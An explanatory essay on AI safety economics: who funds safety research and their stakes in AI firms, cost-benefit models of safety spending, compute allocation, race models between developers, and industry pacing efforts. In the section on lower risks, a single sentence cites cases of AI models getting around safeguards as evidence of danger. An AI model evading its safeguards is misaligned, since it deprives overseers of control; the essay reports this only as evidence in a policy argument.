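The people who fund safety research often own part of the AI industry. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021. Anthropic's announcement also named Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, as investors. So four of the six largest funders in the table either invested in that round or have backers who did. A fifth, the OpenAI Foundation, owns part of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

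The early investors say they backed Anthropic partly because they cared about safety, and most of them were rich before they did. Their investments still put anyone who is supposed to judge the companies in an awkward position. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes SaferAI, which rates AI companies on how they manage risk. Tallinn is its main funder, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and gives input on the ratings method, and it publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. SaferAI has still downgraded companies, so there is no sign that its ratings are simply friendly, but outsiders have no good way to tell. In medicine, an early investor in a drug company who funded an institute to evaluate its drug would have to disclose that.

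Some public bodies also receive support from AI companies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A more practical danger is that safety funding rises and falls with the industry. When AI companies' valuations go up, their shareholders have more to give away, which helps explain how donations could triple in a year. In a slump, donors would have less to give at the same time as companies were looking for research to cut. This happened on a smaller scale in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, paid for by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February and gave about $32 million to AI safety by August. FTX went bankrupt in November, and many groups had to return money they had received after 11 August.

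Government funding is steadier than donations, but the field receives too little of it to replace a lost donor. The British and American institutes' combined yearly budgets equal about five weeks of the grants Coefficient Giving expects to make in 2026.

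## How much spending on AI safety would be justified

Known spending on AI safety will come to roughly $2.2 billion in 2026. Whether that is enough depends on how large the danger is and how much of it money can remove. Governments usually decide how much to spend on safety measures such as crash barriers and flood walls by putting a money value on the lives a measure would save and comparing that with its cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this method to the chance that AI kills everyone.

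### The value of avoiding a 1% risk

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000), but the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, and people could spread it out. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, Jones puts the yearly amount at 5–10% of income.

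The Covid-19 pandemic gives a rough comparison. Americans cut back so much on work, travel and shopping that the economy lost nearly 4% of GDP, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, whereas a country that pays for AI safety also protects everyone else.

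None of this gives weight to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes.

### How spending reduces the risk

A willingness to pay $100,000 is only useful if the money buys safety, so Jones builds a model of what it buys. A typical person has income *y* and spends *x* of it on reducing the risk, which leaves *c* = *y* − *x* to consume. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

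u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here *u* is the satisfaction, or utility, from consumption now, and *V* is the utility of the rest of life if the danger passes. The factor *β* discounts *V* because it lies in the future, and *δ(x)* is the chance of extinction when everyone spends *x*.

One more dollar of spending costs *u′(c)*, the utility of a dollar's worth of consumption. It gains −*δ′(x)* × *βV*, the fall in risk times the value of surviving. Spending should therefore rise until the gain from the last dollar equals its cost. Jones assumes that the risk falls like this:

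δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

- **δ₀** is the risk if nobody spends anything.
- **φ** is the share of that risk that money could ever remove.
- **N** is the number of people, which Jones sets to 1 for simplicity.
- **α** is how quickly spending removes the removable part.

Because of the exponential, each dollar removes less risk than the one before. *αN* is hard to judge intuitively, so Jones calculates it from two other quantities. The first, *ξ*, is the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on reducing it. The second, *T*, is the number of years that spending continues before the danger arrives. Then *αN* = −*T* ln(1 − *ξ*), which is roughly *ξT* when *ξ* is small.

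### When the best amount is zero

The first dollar does the most good, so if even that dollar costs more than it gains, the best amount to spend is nothing. At *x* = 0 an extra dollar lowers the risk by *αNφδ₀*, and it isn't worth spending if

u′(y) > αN × φδ₀ × βV.

Dividing both sides by *u′(y)* and writing *ξT* for *αN* gives Jones's condition for spending nothing:

ξ × T × WTP < 1, where WTP = φδ₀ × βV / u′(y).

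WTP is the willingness to pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of income.

For the main example, Jones starts from the $10 million value of a life, which is about 180 times what an American consumes in a year. Someone with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives in ten years, so the 180 falls to 135, and discounting at 1% a year brings it to about 120. The risk is 1%, of which money can remove half, so WTP is 0.005 × 120 = 0.6 years of income. With *ξ* = 0.5 and *T* = 10, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. That is well above 1, so some spending is worthwhile. (Without the rounding of *αN* to *ξT* it is about 4.)

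A fivefold error in one guess can change the best budget from very large to zero. If the risk is 0.2% instead of 1%, WTP falls to 0.12, the product falls to 0.6, and the best amount to spend is zero. The result is the same if the risk stays at 1% but spending a year's GDP would remove only 10% of the removable part instead of 50%, since 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 is also 0.6.

Because the guesses are so uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, *ξ* from 0 to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and *T* from 5 to 20 years. Two further sets of runs each changed one assumption.

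| Assumptions | Average best share of GDP, each year | Runs in which zero is best | Runs in which at least 1% is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Some value on future people, as many as are alive now | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk from 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

For the United States, 8.1% of GDP is about $2.6 trillion a year, more than three times what the four biggest cloud companies plan to invest in 2026. On these figures, spending enough on AI safety would require far more than matching the investment in AI development.

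### A problem with the yearly figures

These shares look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. In the main example, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, about a quarter of its cost.

The likely cause is that the formula counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If the cost also covers all ten years, *T* cancels out and the condition for spending nothing becomes *ξ* × WTP < 1. The main example then gives 0.3 (0.4 without the rounding) instead of 3, so the best amount to spend is zero. For the same reason, the averages in the simulation must be too high, and zero must be the best amount in more than a third of the runs.

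Large spending can still be justified after the correction, but only if the risk is higher or the spending is more effective. With the other values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year, close to Jones's original average. Setting *ξ* = 0.5 is also pessimistic about the effect of the first few billion dollars, since it implies the country would have to spend some $32 trillion to remove half of the removable risk.

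### Why Growiec and Prettner get higher figures

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) estimates how much consumption a planner acting for all of humanity would give up to remove the risk of extinction from AI completely. If AI had already taken over the main decisions and the economy were growing by 30% a year, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of all consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

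The biggest difference from Jones is that Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest price worth paying for complete safety. Their calculation has no counterpart to *ξ*, so it can't show whether anyone could deliver that safety, or how much to spend on research that might only reduce the risk a little. The comparable number in Jones is $100,000 per person, which is also much larger than a sensible budget.

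The risk is also ten times as large as in Jones's main example. When Growiec and Prettner lower it to a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, the price falls to about 25% of consumption at the same growth rate and a 3% discount rate. Finally, they value humanity's whole future, while Jones values the remaining years of people alive today. The price of avoiding the 10% risk is still 71% of consumption when growth is 5% instead of 30%.

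The paper describes the 1% risks as in line with the views of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who puts the chance of doom below 0.01%, and concludes that even his estimate would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption. But those risks apply only after an AI takeover. In the paper's own illustration of LeCun's view, a takeover has a 0.5% chance of happening, so the 10% is not what someone with that view should give up today.

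Their results also depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With the value they consider realistic, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction in return for 30% growth. If extra consumption loses value somewhat more slowly, the planner would accept a 45% chance. No experiment can settle which value is right for a choice humanity has never faced.

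### If the risk is much lower

Sceptics mostly dispute *δ₀*, the size of the risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly and are slowest to hand over tasks where mistakes are dangerous. People would then find and fix most failures while AI systems still had limited power. They also think estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to base them on.

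The evidence for a high estimate of existential risk from AI is weak. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* points out that the wording of a question can shift such answers and that people handle small probabilities badly. Growiec and Prettner list an estimate of 0.38% from a group of "superforecasters", people with good records at predicting world events.

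Even a low risk of extinction could justify today's spending, because the stakes are so large. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Dividing a yearly budget by that sum gives the smallest reduction in the chance of extinction that would justify the budget. The last three columns show this reduction as a share of the risk, using LeCun's upper limit, the superforecasters' estimate and Jones's main example.

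| Yearly budget | Cut needed in the chance of extinction | If the risk is 0.01% | If it is 0.38% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.2 billion (known safety spending) | 1 in 1.5 million | 0.65% of it | 0.02% | 0.007% |
| $22 billion (ten times as much) | 1 in 150,000 | 6.5% | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| $240 billion (equal to frontier research) | 1 in 14,000 | 71% | 2% | 0.7% |
| $2.6 trillion (8.1% of US GDP) | 1 in 1,300 | impossible | 20% | 8% |

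If the risk is 0.38%, spending ten times as much on safety as today would pay for itself if each year of it removed one five-hundredth of the risk. Spending as much on safety as on AI development would have to remove one-fiftieth each year, which is much harder to promise. On grounds of risk alone, only someone as confident as LeCun that the risk is very low has a good reason to think a tenfold increase would be wasteful. The table understates the benefit because it counts only American lives, although the money comes from several countries.

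Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a calculation like this justifies spending on almost any imagined catastrophe. That is a good reason not to use the table for dangers with no evidence behind them, but there is at least some evidence of danger from AI, including the cases of models getting around safeguards that 22 leaders and ministers cited in September. Distrusting the probabilities doesn't clearly favour spending less either. If people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, as Lashkari suggests they may, they should give extra weight to the worst plausible estimate.

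### If money does not buy safety

A more damaging objection is that *ξ* and *φ* may be close to zero. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Jones listed the evidence on this as an open question when presenting the model in July 2025. Researchers may not know how to control a system more capable than themselves, and they may not get a second try if they fail. Some safety work also makes models more useful and speeds up development, so it could raise the risk. Experienced researchers are also scarce, so a sudden increase in funding could pay for a lot of poor work.

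Asteroid defence shows that research can produce a working method where there was only a vague hope. The United States spent less than $2 billion on it between 2015 and 2024, by Chevalier's rough count, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. The comparison with AI is limited, because an asteroid follows known laws and doesn't change when engineers study it. A better argument for spending more on AI safety is that funders can increase spending in steps and stop if the results are poor. This makes a tenfold rise much easier to defend than Jones's trillions, since it would cost little to find out that *ξ* is low.

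Inspections and limits on development might reduce risk even if *ξ* is low for research, so the budget should include money for them. Lashkari notes that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect the pace of development, so treating safety spending as a separate choice is artificial.

### If the warnings serve the companies

Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals and gain influence over regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of doom at around 10–25% and kept building AI. A costly licence would hurt a start-up more than it would hurt their companies, and warning that their products might end the world makes those products sound powerful.

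In the model, this objection concerns the evidence for *δ₀*, because a company's motive for warning about a risk does not change the risk. It is sensible to ignore the companies' numbers and use those of people who don't sell AI. Their estimates range from the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI since. The objection is much stronger against licensing rules that the companies help to write than against grants to independent researchers, which don't protect the companies from rivals.

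### What governments actually pay

The value of a life in the model, *V*, may also be higher than the value governments act on. Chevalier estimates that around $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence lowered the chance of losing the country's population over ten years by about 12 in a million. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for people with 30 years left to live. Public opposition can't explain the low figure, since only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should not do this work.

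Spending is probably low because voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge and each country hopes another will pay, though people may instead see extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. If the first explanation is right, the low spending is a political failure and *V* should not change. It still suggests that governments will pay far less than a cost-benefit analysis would justify, and Chevalier expects free-riding to be worse for AI because development brings immediate profits.

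### Who should give up compute

A company can also do more safety research without raising any money, by moving some of its existing compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether that compute should come from serving customers or from capability research. In the model, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. A regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, but cannot reduce the services customers would have received in that period by more than 11.5%, or delay any advance by more than a year.

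Taking compute for safety work from customers gives them worse service but doesn't slow development. Taking it from capability research does slow development, which leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each advance, but also means more months of exposure to each dangerous model and a longer wait for better ones. On balance, a unit of safety compute reduces the danger 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, but customers can lose more.

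Whether the compute for extra safety work should come only from customers or also from capability research depends on what happens when development finishes. If the company can then give customers the compute that capability research no longer needs, each month of delay loses a lot of value, and the compute for safety should come from customers. If it can't, delay loses little, and capability research should give up compute too. The first case applies when customers get more than 63.5% of the company's compute after development ends.

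If customers pay and most of the extra safety work is done early, so that it protects against everything that follows, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best plan Gan tested that also slows capability research.

These percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25% is a lower case for comparison. Gan set the productivity of safety research to fit a judgment that a 12-month pause would cut the 75% to 40%. This optimistically assumes that safety research works well, a question that Jones leaves open. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from capability research would reduce the danger less than taking it from customers.

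Whether it is cheaper to take compute for safety research from capability research or from customers also depends on how a company uses its compute today. Gan calculates that capability research becomes the cheaper source once it uses more than 64% of compute, even if customers could use all the compute freed by cutting it. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the cheapest way for Anthropic to do more safety research would be to slow its capability research.

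## Why competing developers do too little about safety

A company that slows its capability research may lose its lead to a rival that carries on. Economists and philosophers have modeled this problem since 2013. They mostly agree that competition makes development more dangerous, but they disagree about when companies could restrain themselves without a government forcing them to.

### The first race model

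Most later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

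Suppose two companies with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But its AI also becomes one percentage point more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the company makes the cut, and its rival does the same for the same reason. They stop cutting at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each company's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would be if both had stayed completely safe.

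With *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, the safety level is *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. They give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity halved | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five companies instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
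| Capability matters twice as much (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that AI development is safest when no developer knows how capable any of them are. When everyone knows all the capabilities, a leader far ahead of its rivals can be careful, but one with a close rival cuts its precautions heavily. The researchers call this danger from shared knowledge an information hazard.

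In this model, each company chooses once and cannot respond to what another does. Real companies compete for years and can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again, so the model does not show that AI companies should keep their progress secret.

### When two companies could pace themselves

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed of AI development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparation, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than racing. While the more advanced company is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, a company's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate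 *β* with its rival's.

Pacing here means staying level with the safety threshold. If both companies race instead, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A company that paces while its rival races gives up more growth than that, (1 − *g*)*α*, because it slows down without getting a slower rival in return. These two amounts divide the possible outcomes into three regions, depending on the hazard, which is the rate at which disasters occur:

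- **Hazard below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*):** racing is stable and lasting pacing is not.
- **Hazard between the two amounts:** both racing and pacing are stable.
- **Hazard above (1 − *g*)*α*:** pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

"Stable" means neither company can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The hazard rises as the frontier moves away from safety, so the comparison uses a constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

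In one of the paper's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls in the middle region. From an even start, each company's future profits are worth 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. A company slightly ahead that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, gets 0.340. Both companies would be 16% better off if they both paced, but they keep racing because whichever slows down alone loses 1.5%.

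The first boundary is worryingly high for a fast-growing industry. Suppose a year of racing would leave each company's profits 65% higher than a year of pacing would, a difference of 0.5 in their growth rates. Pacing could then last only if the hazard exceeded 0.5 a year, or about a 39% chance of disaster within twelve months. Companies in the model care only about their own profits, but Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would slow down sooner if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

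Pacing also has to start early enough. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long loss of growth while the danger continues. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard grows in proportion to how far the frontier is above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety research advances almost as fast as capability research.

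*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the much gloomier conclusion that a bigger catastrophe does not discourage racing at all. In its model, two players decide when to deploy a very powerful AI, and the first to do so gains a decisive advantage. If the AI fails, both suffer equally, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Even a smaller disaster beforehand would not deter them, because the winner would still take everything.

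The models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about the rival. If a rival will deploy anyway, waiting doesn't make anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that slows down can lower the danger, because its rival may slow down in return. Whether a larger danger encourages restraint therefore depends on whether companies expect their rivals to slow down too.

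### When rivals cannot see each other

Developers often have stronger models than the ones they sell, and rivals can't respond to models they don't know about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival is unaware of it. A company that breaks a tacit agreement to pace can use the delay to build a lead, which it keeps even if the rival then races too. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 units of time, or seven months if the rates are yearly. An outside evaluator who worked inside the companies and reported on their unreleased models would shorten the time that rivals are unaware of them.

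Openness helps in the newer model, whereas it mostly hurt in the 2013 one. The newer result is a better guide to AI companies because they interact repeatedly.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two competing companies that can permanently stop developing stronger models. In their model, only development is dangerous, so once both companies have stopped, they can safely keep selling what they have. Both stop in finite time if each immediately sees when the other stops and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from pulling ahead. If detection is slow, the first to stop loses ground to a rival that is still racing and still putting both at risk. Below a certain speed of detection, racing until disaster strikes becomes stable.

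In the paper's main example, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, and stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. Because the gain is so large, a company benefits from stopping first even if detection is very slow, as long as its rival notices within 15 units of time on average and each company is sure the other is rational.

Trust matters because a company may face a rival that will never stop. Suppose detection takes two units of time on average. The model's formulas then give these results:

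| Each company's belief that its rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Either stopping at once or racing until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Two willing companies are unlikely to race forever, and less likely as trust grows |

Faster detection can also backfire. A company loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. At a trust level of about 8%, stopping together is stable when detection takes more than 2.3 units of time, but not when it is faster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection takes less than about 0.6 units.

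The trust needed is low only because racing in the example is close to suicidal. The model also assumes that both companies know how great the danger is, but published estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction range from under 0.01% to more than 90%. Even a rational rival will behave like one that never stops if it sincerely thinks the danger is tiny.

### Three companies and a common rule

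*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and a rule that binds everyone. Its model covers the same period as Gan's model of safety compute, from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Three companies each choose what share of their compute to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future value of all three, and arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level.

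A company will delay for another month only if doing so removes enough danger. Under a rule that applies to every company, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving profits a month later. A company racing its competitors requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 make up for the later profits, 0.5 reflect an externality, since the company counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, and 7.5 make up for its lower chance of winning the prize.

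| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One of the three slows to the common-rule pace | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | differs by company | 57% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
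| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When one of the three companies slows almost to a halt, its rivals also slow somewhat, but risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if all three slowed to that pace. This is the strongest argument in any of these models against relying on one company's voluntary restraint.

Spending more on safety without limiting speed also achieves less than one would hope. If every company raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, racing companies respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that six companies signed in September.

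Many of the model's inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75%, the productivity of safety research and the number of companies all rest on the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value. Gan also sets the strength of the contest, which isn't measured, to whatever value makes three companies choose to spend 50% of their compute on capability research. Gan therefore assumes, rather than shows, that racing companies would take 18 months, and uses the model to calculate how much longer they would take under a common rule.

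If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a shared rule reduces it to about 4%, a much smaller gain than when the chance starts at 75%. If the chance is below about 12%, no level of competition reproduces the assumed race. The median estimate in surveys of AI researchers is even lower, at 5–10%, but those estimates aren't conditional on a period of rapid progress, which should increase the danger.

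The 69-month figure is especially doubtful because it assumes that compute will keep doubling every six months while companies use almost none of it for capability research. Companies buy chips largely because investors expect stronger models, so a rule that strict would probably shrink the supply of compute and slow progress even further. The row with at most 12 months of delay is closer to what a government might try, and the chance of catastrophe in that row is still 47%.

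In the model, companies would slow to the common-rule pace without any speed limit if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read the published ones too, which Gan leaves out.

### An experiment with human players

All these models assume that companies calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. The players were paired, and each acted as a company developing a technology.

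In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 units of play money, or the two split it if they tied. But anyone who won or tied could lose everything in a setback, and the chance of this rose the more often they had chosen Unsafe. For players who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

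The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. A separate test of how much risk a player liked to take did not predict the player's choices in the race either. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe somewhat more often. (One caption in the paper states the opposite, but the test results point this way.)

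The findings about rivalry all come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers did after seeing that the predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a round in which only the opponent had played Unsafe as after a round in which both had played Safe. However, this effect was weaker and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance in the type of analysis that the researchers had planned for their question about risk preferences.

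The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step further ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which only the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimate had the opposite sign. The experiment therefore does not prove that falling behind makes people take more risks.

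The game also leaves out the shared danger central to the other models, because a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Anonymous players in a race of about nine rounds may behave very differently from a company's board. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that one side's risk-taking encourages the other's. The paper rightly calls for tests with monitoring and binding commitments.

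### What the companies have done

Leading executives have described a situation much like the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's first model. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*.

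A month later, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* had committed the company to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Race models predict that such a promise will not last, since the company that keeps it takes on all of the disadvantage and achieves only part of the benefit. A less flattering explanation fits equally well: the promise was easy to make in 2023 and became hard to keep once it might apply.

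OpenAI's charter contains an even bolder promise, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AI with general human-level abilities before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. In the 2013 model, that would amount to cutting enmity to zero, which would remove the danger. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was close enough and safe enough, so the rival could hardly count on the promise.

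In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter had 1,386 signatures by mid-September, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The signatories asked for help with a collective slowdown, which is much easier for an employee to support than a slowdown at their own company alone.

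Amodei made a similar call in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed it. Critics such as the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. That suspicion is hard to test from the executives' statements alone, because a company could sign the same call whether it sincerely wanted a common rule or wanted to shut out newcomers, and it would lose nothing until a rule took effect.

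### Why the companies cannot simply agree

American competition law makes a private agreement risky. Competitors that agree to limit what they produce usually look like a cartel, and developers that agree to pause training might too. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from working together on safety. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation were allowed. That same year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

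Competition law is a much smaller obstacle to other kinds of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an arrangement for members to share safety information. Felstead also lists joint reporting of accidents, shared compute for safety work and an agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Of these, only the pause would directly slow development, and it is also the most likely to raise concerns under competition law.

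Gan distinguishes agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, and notes that American authorities weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and safety standards. Companies could argue this in court, but they might not win. Competition law also can't explain why a company doesn't slow down on its own, since doing so is legal. Removing the legal risk would help only if companies could also check that everyone was keeping the agreement.

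### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic slowed down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes legislation, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

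The race models, read strictly, would not predict this, because the delay slows Anthropic down and no rival had promised to match it. Companies evidently have some room to act on other motives, or expect a better reputation to make up for the lost time. But the delay's effect is small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Other developers are also free to carry on.

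A delay of two or three days adds almost no time for safety research or new laws, but it may matter more as a signal. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies stop more readily when they believe their rivals might stop too, and a company that slows down to its own disadvantage is more believable than one that only signs a letter. If no rival follows in the next few months, the signal will have failed.

### Does a careful company at the frontier help?

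Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also point to the commitments Anthropic dropped in February. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

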